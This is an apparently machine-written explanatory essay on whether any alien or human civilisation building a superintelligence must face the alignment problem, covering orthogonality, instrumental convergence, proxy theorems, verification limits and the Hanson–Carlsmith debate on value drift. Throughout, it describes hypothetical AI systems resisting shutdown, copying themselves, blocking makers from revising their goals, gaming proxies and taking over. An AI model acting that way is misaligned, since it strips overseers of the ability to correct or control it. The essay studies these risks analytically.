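# Whether every intelligent civilisation must face the problem of aligning a superintelligence

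## What the question asks

The alignment problem is the problem of getting a created mind to pursue what its makers want, or would want on reflection. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied it almost entirely as a human problem, because human companies build the machines, largely out of human text, and human beings stand to lose if the machines end up with the wrong goals. Yet several of the best-known arguments for worrying about the problem concern goals, planning and the difficulty of spelling out what one values. They make no mention of human beings, and they seem to apply just as well to intelligent aliens. The question is whether any species that develops advanced technology must eventually face the alignment problem, or whether the problem depends on the biology and history of *Homo sapiens*.

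The answer also matters for humans. If aligning a superintelligence is difficult because of something peculiar to humans, such as their quarrels or their complicated values, then people might reduce the difficulty by changing that thing. But if the difficulty comes from the nature of intelligent machines, changing the people who build them won't remove it.

### The terms

In this report, a technological civilisation is a population of intelligent beings that accumulates knowledge across generations and can build complex machines. Astronomers who search for signals from other worlds use a narrower idea. In *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature*, Wright, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) define intelligence, for the purposes of that search, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. They advise against using "intelligent" to mean "technological"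 in general, because intelligence is much broader. *Seti with Ska*, a paper on what a large radio telescope could look for, points out that defining intelligence as problem solving would include bacteria, and defining it as tool use would include crows and apes. Wright and colleagues also mention beaver dams and the tunnels under anthills as borderline cases. The definition used here excludes both because it requires accumulated knowledge, and neither dams nor anthills become more elaborate from one generation to the next. It does not require that anyone could detect the civilisation from a distance.

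A superintelligence is an artificial mind that greatly outperforms its makers at nearly every intellectual task. Human documents measure it against humans. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a rush to build one, describes a machine that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. If the standard is the makers instead, the threshold depends on how capable they are, so a machine that greatly outperforms one species might only match another.

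The definition of alignment needs the same adjustment. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties it to "human intentions, values, or norms", and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the problem as making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. Replacing "human" and "we" with "the makers" lets the definition apply to any civilisation. Calling a machine aligned then no longer implies that its goals are good. If a species wanted only to cover its planet in coral, and its machine faithfully did so, the machine would be aligned even if neighbouring species objected.

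The word "want" is also hard to apply to today's systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, these systems have, so most alignment research in practice deals with behaviour alone. That is sensible when researchers can observe the machine, but nobody can observe one that another species has built, so the general question has to be put in terms of goals.

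### Four claims in one

The statement that every technological civilisation must face the alignment problem bundles together four claims, any of which could fail while the others stood:

1. Every technological species that lasts long enough becomes able to build a superintelligence.
2. It does build one.
3. The machine's goals do not come out right unless the makers work at it.
4. That work is about equally hard for all makers.

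People often assert the first two together. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of a year's writing on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, lists a paper in which Gale and colleagues argued that the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes its makers, is both near and universal. But a species might be able to build a superintelligence and decline to, out of prudence or distaste. Another might build one that picked up its makers' values during construction without any special effort.

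The first three claims can be written as a chain of fractions. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a paper on what one example of life can tell us, set out the rule, which also lies behind the Drake equation that astronomers use to estimate the number of detectable civilisations. Applied to long-lasting technological species, it gives:

share that must work at alignment = (share able to build) × (share of those that build) × (share of builders whose machines go wrong without effort)

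If each fraction were nine-tenths, to pick a number for illustration, their product would be about 0.73. Alignment would then be a very common problem but not a universal one, because "every" requires all three fractions to equal one.

The claim of equal difficulty compares how hard the task is for different makers. It is not part of the product, and a person can accept everything else and reject it. Imagine two species that will each build a superintelligence, and will each get a machine with the wrong goals if they are careless. Members of the first live for thousands of years, agree about nearly everything and have no rivals. They can test their designs for ten generations before switching anything on. Members of the second live briefly, in competing states, and cannot agree on what they would want the machine to do. They have perhaps a few years before a competitor goes first. Both species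 face the alignment problem, but it would be odd to insist that it is equally hard for them.

The example is invented, and how much such differences would really matter is an open question. But it suggests that the difficulty has two sources. Part of it depends on how building methods shape a machine's goals and how well anyone can inspect the result. That part might be much the same everywhere, as the strength of steel is. The rest depends on how complicated the makers' wants are and how patient they are, and there is no obvious reason why these should be the same across the galaxy.

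### Two theses that do not mention humans

Much of the argument that the problem is general rests on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an artificial intelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Its intelligence would not make it lose interest in that goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The existence of moral truths would therefore not by itself refute the thesis, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivate those who grasp them. Bostrom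 also compares such a machine with an evolved alien, which would probably care about food, injury and its young and, if it were social, might resent free-riders and care about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things, so a species could have less in common with a machine it built than with an alien species it has never met.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If the thesis is true, a sufficiently clever machine is not guaranteed to share its makers' values, but it does not follow that makers would often produce a sand-counter by accident. The claim that goals go wrong by default also requires an account of how machines acquire goals. The usual one is that makers train a machine on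 a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, and the machine learns the proxy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad is unimpressed by such cases, which mostly involve very simple systems, and points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. This reply has some force, but a machine that can explain what its makers want does not necessarily want the same thing.

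Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies drives and described them as "present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. Because the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and further reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take what resources it can. It has these reasons even though nobody gave it a fear of death, and the reasoning does not depend on what species built it.

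How much follows is disputed. Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad does not rob banks, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophic claim needs its own argument, and in Thorstad's view the leading arguments do not supply one. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, imagines an agent whose goals come from a random draw that favours no outcome in advance, and asks whether it would more likely than not choose the more powerful position. In a certain sense it would, but in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without already knowing something about its goals, which limits how useful the result is for prediction. The prediction is stronger for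 agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence among much weaker makers could be such an agent.

Treating a machine's goals as a random draw is a fair way to represent ignorance but a poor model of engineering. Makers of any species would have particular goals in mind for their machines, and the goals the machines ended up with would presumably be related to those. Neither thesis establishes how closely the two would match in a typical first attempt.

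### Facing the problem and failing at it

The claim that every civilisation must eventually face the alignment problem does not imply that every civilisation must fail at it. Similarly, any people that sails out of sight of land must find some way to navigate, and plenty of peoples have done so. Some who are pessimistic about humanity's chances with alignment still guess that most species get through.

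A second distinction is between a conditional claim and a factual one. The conditional claim is that any species that builds a superintelligence will have to work on the machine's goals, which could be true even if no species ever built one. The factual claim adds that every species does reach this point, so it depends on everything that might stop them earlier, from asteroid impacts to a lasting ban on the research. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence support only the conditional claim. Misaligned machines could help explain the Great Filter, meaning whatever makes visible, expanding civilisations rare, only if the factual claim were true and the failure rate were high.

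### Reasoning from one case

We have observed only one technological civilisation, our own. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) illustrate the difficulty of generalising from such a case with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball and it is white, that is some reason to think white balls are common. But suppose you were asleep while someone drew ball after ball, and they woke you only when a white one appeared. You were bound to see white, so you learn almost nothing about the proportion except that it is not zero. Living things that wonder how common life is are in the same position, because they could not ask the question unless life had arisen at least once.

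Balbi and Lingam estimated how low the probability of life starting on a habitable planet could plausibly be, given that life exists on Earth. If that probability is p and the galaxy has N habitable planets, the chance of life appearing at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. They combined this formula with three different starting assumptions about p. With ten thousand habitable planets, the 95 per cent lower bound on p was about 5 in 100 for the optimistic assumption, 5.5 in 100,000 for a neutral one, and 3.6 in a thousand million million for the pessimistic one. All three calculations used the same evidence, so the bound depended almost entirely on the starting assumption.

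Brewer and colleagues think a single case can tell us somewhat more. In their example, a woman who knows nothing of national populations learns that she was born in Wales. Her probability that Wales has more people than the United States should rise from one half to three quarters. Similarly, suppose humans build a superintelligence and count as a fair draw from all technological species. Someone who began by treating every possible share of species that build one as equally likely should now be 75 per cent confident that more than half do. Their confidence that at least 99 in 100 do should rise only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if only species close to building a superintelligence would think to ask the question, the sleeper is the better comparison and even these modest increases disappear.

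The human case alone can barely support a claim about every civilisation, although it could refute one. If humans built a superintelligence and its goals turned out right without any effort to align them, the claim that effort is always needed would be false. But humans have not yet built one, so there is no completed case against which to test most of the universal claim. Waiting for the result also introduces a bias, because a species that failed badly enough would not survive to record it.

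Some of the evidence has to come from animals and AI systems. Animal species have evolved partly independently, so comparing them can help show how social life shapes what a creature cares about, and therefore how the makers of a superintelligence might differ. But all animals share one planet and a common ancestor, and only humans have built complex machines. AI systems can be studied by the thousand. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for instance, treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and tests for it in a language model at successive stages of training, using a second model to score each answer for signs of such reasoning. Experiments like this bear directly on what goals machines end up with, but humans made every machine in them. Claims about the minds of actual aliens are guesswork, which can show that a possibility is coherent but not that it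 is common.

One view is that any maker of a mind smarter than itself faces an alignment problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this view in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they consider universal kindness much more likely to be found in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI. Another view treats AI as one case of an older and wider problem, the difficulty of producing successors of any kind who keep caring about what their makers cared about. Sceptics doubt that there is a general problem, either because they think the fear reflects human nature or because they expect intelligence itself to bring good values. Heylighen (2026) gives a version of the first reason in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the urges to survive and dominate come from natural selection and that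 language models lack them because they never went through it.

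## The view that the problem arises for any maker of a smarter mind

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty comes from the relation between a maker and its machine. The makers know roughly what they want, but the machine acts on whatever goals the building process gave it, and if it is much more capable than its makers, its goals determine what happens. This reasoning applies whatever species the makers are. Arguments for the view range from fables to theorems, and they differ considerably in how much they assume.

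### Pebble-sorters and correct nests

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, but the pebble-sorters never notice this and can't explain what makes a size correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29 and find a heap of 8 absurd. A revered leader once proclaimed a heap of 91 (7 × 13), and educated opinion took centuries to turn against it. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 (19 × 103). The war ended when a philosopher exhibited a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

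The pebble-sorters are close to building artificial intelligence. The Heap Relativists, a school of cynics, warn that a machine might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most pebble-sorters find this too silly to discuss. They believe that cleverness has always gone with correct heaps, because educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed, while their nearest evolutionary cousins make only heaps of 2 or 3 and the occasional 9, and fish make none. They conclude that a mind the size of a planet will surely get heaps right. They think that even a machine built to make as many heaps of 91 as possible would see its error and rewrite its own goal.

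This last step fails. A machine able to rewrite its goal would use the goal it already has to decide whether to do so. Switching to heaps of 101 would mean fewer heaps of 91 in future, which is a loss by its present standard, so it would leave the goal alone. It could do this while knowing that 91 is not prime and that its makers had come to regret the instruction. The pebble-sorters' evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it comes entirely from themselves and their relatives. If those creatures all inherited a liking for primes, greater intelligence would have helped them find what they already wanted, but a machine would not have inherited that liking.

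Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a similar parable about bird-like aliens who evolved to feel that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. The parable continues online in *Orthogonality*, where one bird hopes that other, advanced aliens would come to see the point of correct nests. It reasons that they would be rich by then, so putting the right number of stones in their homes would cost them almost nothing. The other bird replies that correct nests would not be a priority for such aliens at all. She grants that the aliens might know love and friendship, but is less hopeful about any "mechanical creature" they made by accident, because the process that produced it would be so unlike evolution.

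Yudkowsky and Soares support the birds' dialogue with an argument about tiny titanium cubes. A person who must sell cubes to feed a family can work out how to make a great many of them, and will keep going even after noticing that cubes are dull. In another mind, the same mental machinery could drive cube-making directly, without a further goal such as feeding a family.

One reader objected, in a comment under the pebble story, that a superintelligence would easily see that its makers were after primes, so if they programmed it to build "correct" heaps, it would build prime ones. This is a fair point against the story, but it assumes that the makers can aim the machine at what they mean by "correct" and not merely at the examples they gave it. Suppose they showed it every size from 3 to 13 and marked 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as correct. The rule "odd, and not 9" fits all of those examples, but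 it also fits 15, 91 and 1957, which are not prime. A machine that had taken that rule as its goal might later work out what its makers had meant and still have no reason to switch. Another reader observed that the pebble-sorters could have programmed in the pattern themselves if they had found it. That is true, although most makers' values are presumably harder to write down than primality.

The parables show that any species could mistakenly expect a smarter mind to share its values, and that the mistake would feel like common sense to those making it. Human readers can spot the pebble-sorters' mistake because they have no feelings about heaps of 91. But the stories do not show that machines usually go wrong. The pebble-sorters throw algorithms together at random until something intelligent emerges, which is about as careless as a maker can be. To show that more careful makers would also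 fail, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate claim about gradient descent, in which engineers grow a mind by repeatedly making small adjustments to a network's numbers to improve its score. They think this process tends to produce strange and unintended preferences. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they add that this can happen even if the makers ask for nothing evil or foolish.

That claim is about one building method, and another species might use a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, which is that a primate can guess what another primate feels by using its own brain as a model. A machine with a different design can't do this and must learn about its makers from the outside. This would hold for most makers, except perhaps those who built their machine as a close copy of their own brains. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares do not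 regard alignment as impossible in principle. They expect that engineers with many decades and unlimited retries would find ways to make it more tractable.

### Proxies that leave something out

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treat his wish as an incomplete description of what he wanted, and ask when such incompleteness is disastrous. They write of a "human" and a "robot", but explain in a footnote that these words stand for any designer and any artificial agent.

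In their model, the state of the world is a list of L quantities, s₁ to s_L, that the maker cares about. The maker's welfare U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each quantity, so once the resources are fully used, more of one quantity means less of another. Each quantity has a minimum. The maker gives the machine a proxy that includes only J of the quantities, where J < L, and then leaves the machine alone. The machine keeps raising the proxy's value until it can raise it no further.

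Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, even if the machine has no malice and misunderstands nothing. Otherwise the machine could reduce a missing quantity a little further, put the freed resources into one included in the proxy and raise its score, so the state would not have been final.

Ending at the floor need not be terrible, since the floor can be comfortable. The main theorem says it can be terrible when, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u must be compact for every u.) Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of welfare, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully pursuing the proxy leaves the maker at or below that level. If the condition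 fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, combined with some technical assumptions about costs, are enough to satisfy the condition.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a maker has 12 units of a resource to divide among three goods, and its welfare is the sum of their natural logarithms:

U = ln a + ln b + ln c, where a + b + c = 12

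The logarithm makes the first units of each good matter most. The best division is four units each, which gives 3 × ln 4, or about 4.16. If the maker tells a machine to maximise ln a + ln b and forgets to include c, the machine moves everything it can out of c and splits it between a and b. The maker's loss depends on how far the machine can reduce c.

| Lowest level c can reach | a and b, each | Proxy score | Maker's welfare |
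|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 3.58 | −3.32 |
| 0.000001 | almost 6 | 3.58 | −10.23 |

From the third row to the last, the proxy rises by less than 0.02 while welfare falls by more than 11. A person would stop long before that point, but the machine continues because the proxy is still rising. If we measure each good by its logarithm, so that its level can fall without limit, the example satisfies the conditions of the theorem exactly.

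The same machine would be harmless to other kinds of maker. If a maker values only a and b, its welfare is the proxy score, which rises from 2.77 to 3.58 as c falls from 4 to 0.001. If a maker values all three goods but will accept any one in place of another, its welfare is a + b + c, which stays at 12 when the machine runs c down, even though the maker's instructions left c out. But for a maker with many separate needs like those in the table, each further good that the proxy omits and the machine runs down to 0.001 adds another −6.9 to welfare.

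The theorem does not refer to any particular species, but the size of the loss depends on what the makers value. Any maker whose proxy omits something irreplaceable is exposed to this loss. Species may differ in how many such things they value and in whether they can list them all, but the model assumes that the proxy is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell justify that assumption by saying that listing everything a human cares about is difficult and resource-intensive. That reason would not apply to pebble-sorters who had discovered prime numbers, because they could state everything they care about in one line.

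The theorem also assumes that the maker sets the proxy once and never revises it. Suppose the goods start at a = 1, b = 1 and c = 10, for a welfare of about 2.30. A machine maximising ln a + ln b would at first greatly help the maker, who is short of a and b. Welfare would rise to 4.16, when the three goods are equal, and then fall. A maker who was watching could stop the machine at that point or give it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement, provided that the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than its makers can react. The makers must also remain able to revise the proxy. If the machine might use up any amount of c to gain a tiny amount of a, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to alter anything the proxy doesn't mention, so that any rise in the proxy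 is also a rise in welfare. But the machine would then have to leave alone many things that nobody has specified.

Any species could use these remedies, but they are least reliable with a superintelligence. It could act faster than its makers could respond, and according to the argument from instrumental convergence, it would have a reason to stop them from changing its proxy.

Developers train modern language models on examples, people's ratings and written principles, rather than giving them a list of two goods out of three. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that these are also proxies, since the model has to generalise from a finite number of them to situations nobody foresaw. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved performance by the true standard and then made it worse,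 as in the example. This is some evidence that the theoretical model captures something real about trained systems, though humans made every system in those experiments.

### Whether makers could check the machine first

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why no inspection procedure can work for every machine. Makers who doubt their proxy may therefore not be able to settle the doubt by inspecting the finished machine before they switch it on.

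Suppose, generously, that the makers already have a judge, a program that looks at any input and the machine's output and correctly decides whether that output is acceptable. They want a verifier, a second program that reads a machine's code and reports whether the judge would approve of everything the machine could ever do. Now suppose someone writes a machine that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the machine's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the machine produces an unacceptable output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable outputs. The verifier is wrong either way, so the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for all machines. This is an instance of Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which states that every non-trivial question about what programs do is undecidable.

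This is the most universal of the arguments, because it assumes nothing about the makers except that their computers are no more powerful in principle than ours, and an alien mathematician could also prove it. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check them by going through every case, but there can be too many cases to check in practice. A network that takes a 300-bit input has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

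However, the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out building an aligned machine or knowing that it is aligned. The same mathematics shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, yet programmers write programs every day that they can prove will stop, by designing them so that the proof is easy. Melo and colleagues recommend doing the same with alignment, by starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Makers could build an unlimited number of different machines this way.

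They also describe a cruder method, in which the judge checks each of the machine's outputs before it reaches the world and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system is then aligned by construction, as long as the machine always finishes its computation and produces an output to check. An agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so they propose forcing it to stop with a counter or similar device. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the paper restates established theorems, and that guaranteeing the machine stops only makes it possible to check alignment, without making the machine aligned.

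The value of the guarantee is disputed for a machine that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that makers can in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This seems too strong as a practical conclusion, because the result again rules out only a method that decides every case. A machine could refuse every modification that did not come with a proof of safety. It would then have to reject some improvements that were in fact safe, and Gumbau Mezquita does acknowledge that such methods sacrifice generality. The makers would also need to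 trust that whatever their machine builds follows the same rule.

In practice, the difficulty therefore depends on how a species makes its machines. The theorem might have little effect on a species that assembled minds from parts it understood. A species that trained them, as humans do, would get a large collection of numbers that nobody designed for easy proof, so its position would be closer to that of someone given an arbitrary program. Even then, the mathematical results describe the worst case. Großmann, who is pessimistic about alignment in general, notes that they do not make every restricted system or every property hard to verify.

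### Makers who lack the concepts

Melo and colleagues assume that the judge exists, and say that defining one would be the main practical difficulty. A superintelligence may pose a more basic difficulty. Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a maker far less intelligent than its machine may lack the concepts needed to state sensible instructions. Humans cannot give a direct example, because they can conceive of any option they can describe. Conitzer therefore puts humans in the machine's position and ants in the maker's, and writes a series of short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

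The thought experiment assumes that the humans follow the ants' instructions, and leaves aside how anyone achieved this. It also assumes that the ants cannot improve their own brains. Being aligned with the ants means doing what they would want by their own concepts, rather than what a kindly human would think best for them.

In the opening memoir, the humans do work that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. When an unexplained disease begins to kill the ants, the humans keep building bridges because nobody has given them a reason to study disease. Conitzer then loosens the instructions in various ways. Humans who may act as they like, and who find deep satisfaction in killing anteaters, set up vast anteater farms so that there will always be more to kill. Humans who may study the world but only give advice identify the fungus causing the disease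 but cannot explain it to an ant. If they may also act, but only in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but cannot develop an antifungal drug. In each of the last two cases, many colonies die even though the humans know the cause.

Two more memoirs give the humans much greater freedom. In one, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but humans may use everything else to defend it. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect a few ants on Earth, who have no idea that other planets exist. They will never send ants to live on those planets, because that would change the anthill. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, it decides that some ants should travel at close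 to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. It is unclear whether the ants would want this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the proposal would no longer be much like an ant.

In all the memoirs, the ants face a trade-off. Instructions that stay within the ants' concepts waste most of what humans could do for them, but instructions that go beyond those concepts leave the important decisions to the humans. The same trade-off should arise for any maker, human or not, when the gap in understanding between maker and machine is wide enough, even if the machine is perfectly obedient. It usefully complements the theorem about proxies, because in that model the makers could at least have named the good they left out.

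The argument depends heavily on how much more intelligent the machine is than its makers. The gap need not be as wide as the one between humans and ants, and Conitzer considers several less extreme machines to which the memoirs may not apply. One reaches, in every subject, only the level that a gifted person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. Its makers could still follow its explanations with effort and have a useful say in its decisions. Another is dangerous only because it is very fast or exceptionally good at engineering. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident that a superintelligence would stop at the first machine's level, and suggests that quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century, may already be near the limit of human comprehension.

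The comparison with ants may overstate the problem for these makers. Ants have no general language and cannot learn what a fungus is. Members of a technological civilisation can teach one another, as when people who knew about microbes taught others who had never heard of them. Such a species could ask its machine to explain a proposal, have its young study it for thirty years, and then decide. This would help with many ideas that are merely unfamiliar, especially if the species were patient. It would not help with ideas its brains could never grasp, and nobody knows how many important ideas are like that.

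Some of the bad outcomes are also worse than others. The anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if humans had never existed, but most of the other memoirs describe help that fell short of what it could have been. Conitzer allows that makers might settle for one of these arrangements if they acknowledged its limits. An obedient machine that repaired bridges and kept predators away could be a considerable success for a species with modest ambitions, at least until a threat like the fungus arrived.

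Conitzer suggests that doing much better than this might require resolving every real problem in philosophy, including whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, makers might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a machine that could discover them. But they would have to care more about what is right than about their own interests. Conitzer asks what humans would do if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. A machine that did this might be good, but it would not be aligned with its makers unless they would have wanted that outcome.

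## The view that every maker of successors faces it, with or without AI

A civilisation makes new minds by raising children as well as by building machines, and after enough generations its descendants may want things that their ancestors would have hated. The economist Robin Hanson therefore thinks the alignment problem is much older and wider than AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he considers the worry that continued change will take civilisation somewhere its present members would not choose, and replies that "AI isn't the fundamental problem here". If he is right, a species that never built a superintelligence would still face a large part of the alignment problem.

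### Descendants who want other things

Hanson's argument has five steps:

1. What people value depends heavily on the culture that raises them, and human cultures vary a great deal.
2. Over the past hundred thousand years cultures have changed greatly, roughly as fast as technology and the economy changed.
3. In the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster.
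4. Our descendants will therefore soon have very different values from ours. In the language of AI safety, they will be unaligned.
5. If this happens soon enough, they will live alongside us and be more powerful than we are.

At fifty times the past rate, a thousand years' worth of cultural change would take twenty years. Someone who lived to eighty would see four thousand years' worth, roughly as much as separates us from Hammurabi's subjects.

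Hanson concludes that the fear of AI is mostly a fear of the future. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing this fear with older worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question inherited traditions.

Hanson also argues that AIs are unlikely to kill their makers. Companies will design AIs to fill jobs that humans now do, which should make them think and act roughly as humans do. Most mistakes will harm the companies and their customers, so they have good reason to test for them. Hanson also doubts that people are peaceful mainly out of kindness. Working adults could in principle band together, kill the retired and take their property. Hanson thinks they hold back mainly because they fear punishment, and because one successful grab would make the next one easier, perhaps with the first grabbers as its victims. AIs would face the same deterrents.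 Hanson puts the chance that a single AI will rapidly improve itself, change its goals and take over at much less than one per cent, because this would require several things that have each been rare in the history of technology.

The first of the five steps is a claim about humans. A technological civilisation has to pass on knowledge, but its values need not be as easy to change as its knowledge. Members of another species might learn chemistry from their elders but get nearly all their values from their genes. The argument therefore covers only species whose young learn what to care about, which may be most technological species but not necessarily all.

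### Why drift might call for more care

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson's charge that people worried about AI are "othering" AIs, which means treating them as a threat because they are different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone or seize their property, and more likely to fill the future with something worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so to him the extra fear looks like mere loyalty to one's own group.

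Carlsmith grants that human values have changed dramatically and that Hanson has noticed something uncomfortable. Most of us would hesitate to control what future people want, and Carlsmith thinks anyone planning to control what AIs want should feel some of the same hesitation.

Carlsmith thinks the claim that AIs will be like us is under-argued. Training an AI to fit into the human economy does not obviously give it human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Hanson's own example of retired people shows the weakness, because working adults expect to retire one day and so have a personal interest in retired people's safety, while no AI expects to become human.

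One reader defended Hanson in a comment under Carlsmith's essay, arguing that AIs may not act as a group. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they have never thought of themselves as a group. If AIs are just as divided, any AI that a plotter approaches might expose the plot. Another reader replied that this works only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Otherwise, humans could lose out whether or not the AIs were united.

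Carlsmith then supposes Hanson is right that, even without AI, our descendants will drift until the world they make is worthless by our standards. That would give anyone who cares how the future goes a reason to exert more control over it. Human drift would be a second problem, and it would not make the problem of aligning AI any smaller.

Hanson responds by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to keep their descendants Greek. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the case against slavery, would agree that preventing abolition would have been a mistake. In that case later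 generations did what Aristotle would have wanted. But this defence isn't open to Hanson, who holds that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would be horrified even after full reflection, their example is a poor argument for letting our own descendants' values drift.

Alignment covers what makers would want on reflection, so descendants who corrected their ancestors' mistakes would be aligned with them, even if the ancestors would have been shocked at first. Only the remaining changes in values over history count as misalignment, or value drift in the worrying sense. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much remains, but nobody can ask people from the past what they would have wanted on reflection. A cautious species should therefore limit which changes it tries to control. Carlsmith does not propose locking in anyone's present opinions, since that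 would block improvements they would have welcomed.

### Whether AI differs in kind or in degree

Children also replace their parents, and people don't usually call this a catastrophe. AI might differ from children in how fast it changes, how long makers and successors live side by side, and what the successors inherit.

Speed and overlap are closely connected. Suppose that values drift steadily and that people keep the values of their youth. Then:

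widest gap between living generations = length of life × speed of change

A life of eighty years at fifty times the old speed of change produces the same gap as a life of four thousand years at the old speed. Faster change is a difference of degree, not of kind, and AI is only one possible cause of it, but a large enough difference of degree can still matter a great deal. Human children start out helpless and spend years learning from people who are stronger than they are. By the time they run things, their parents have had decades to argue with them, write wills and save for old age. These precautions would be of little use against a successor that went from helpless to dominant in a month. Hanson accepts that the old would be less likely to keep their property after a sudden takeover by one AI than after a gradual change involving the whole world, but he thinks their property is far from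 safe in either case if a decade brings a thousand years of change.

Shared ancestry is harder to treat as a matter of degree. A child's brain follows the same plan as its parents' brains, and in every culture we know of, most people care about food, company and their own young. This limits how far human values can drift, although nobody knows how tight the limit is. A machine need not have this limit. Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that we make some descendants from metal and mathematics and others through sex and parenting. The material probably doesn't matter, and Carlsmith notes that people worried about AI generally aren't worried about the silicon itself. But sex and parenting also give a child a brain like its parents', and with it some of their concerns.

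Machines could inherit different amounts of this. In his Quillette essay, Hanson predicts that people will eventually run copies of human brains on artificial hardware. Such a copy would have human ancestry in every relevant sense, and its values might drift much as a person's do. A language model inherits human writing but not the brains that produced it. A machine that learned only from a score in some artificial task might inherit almost nothing. Hanson's comparison of AI with children therefore gets weaker as the machine inherits less.

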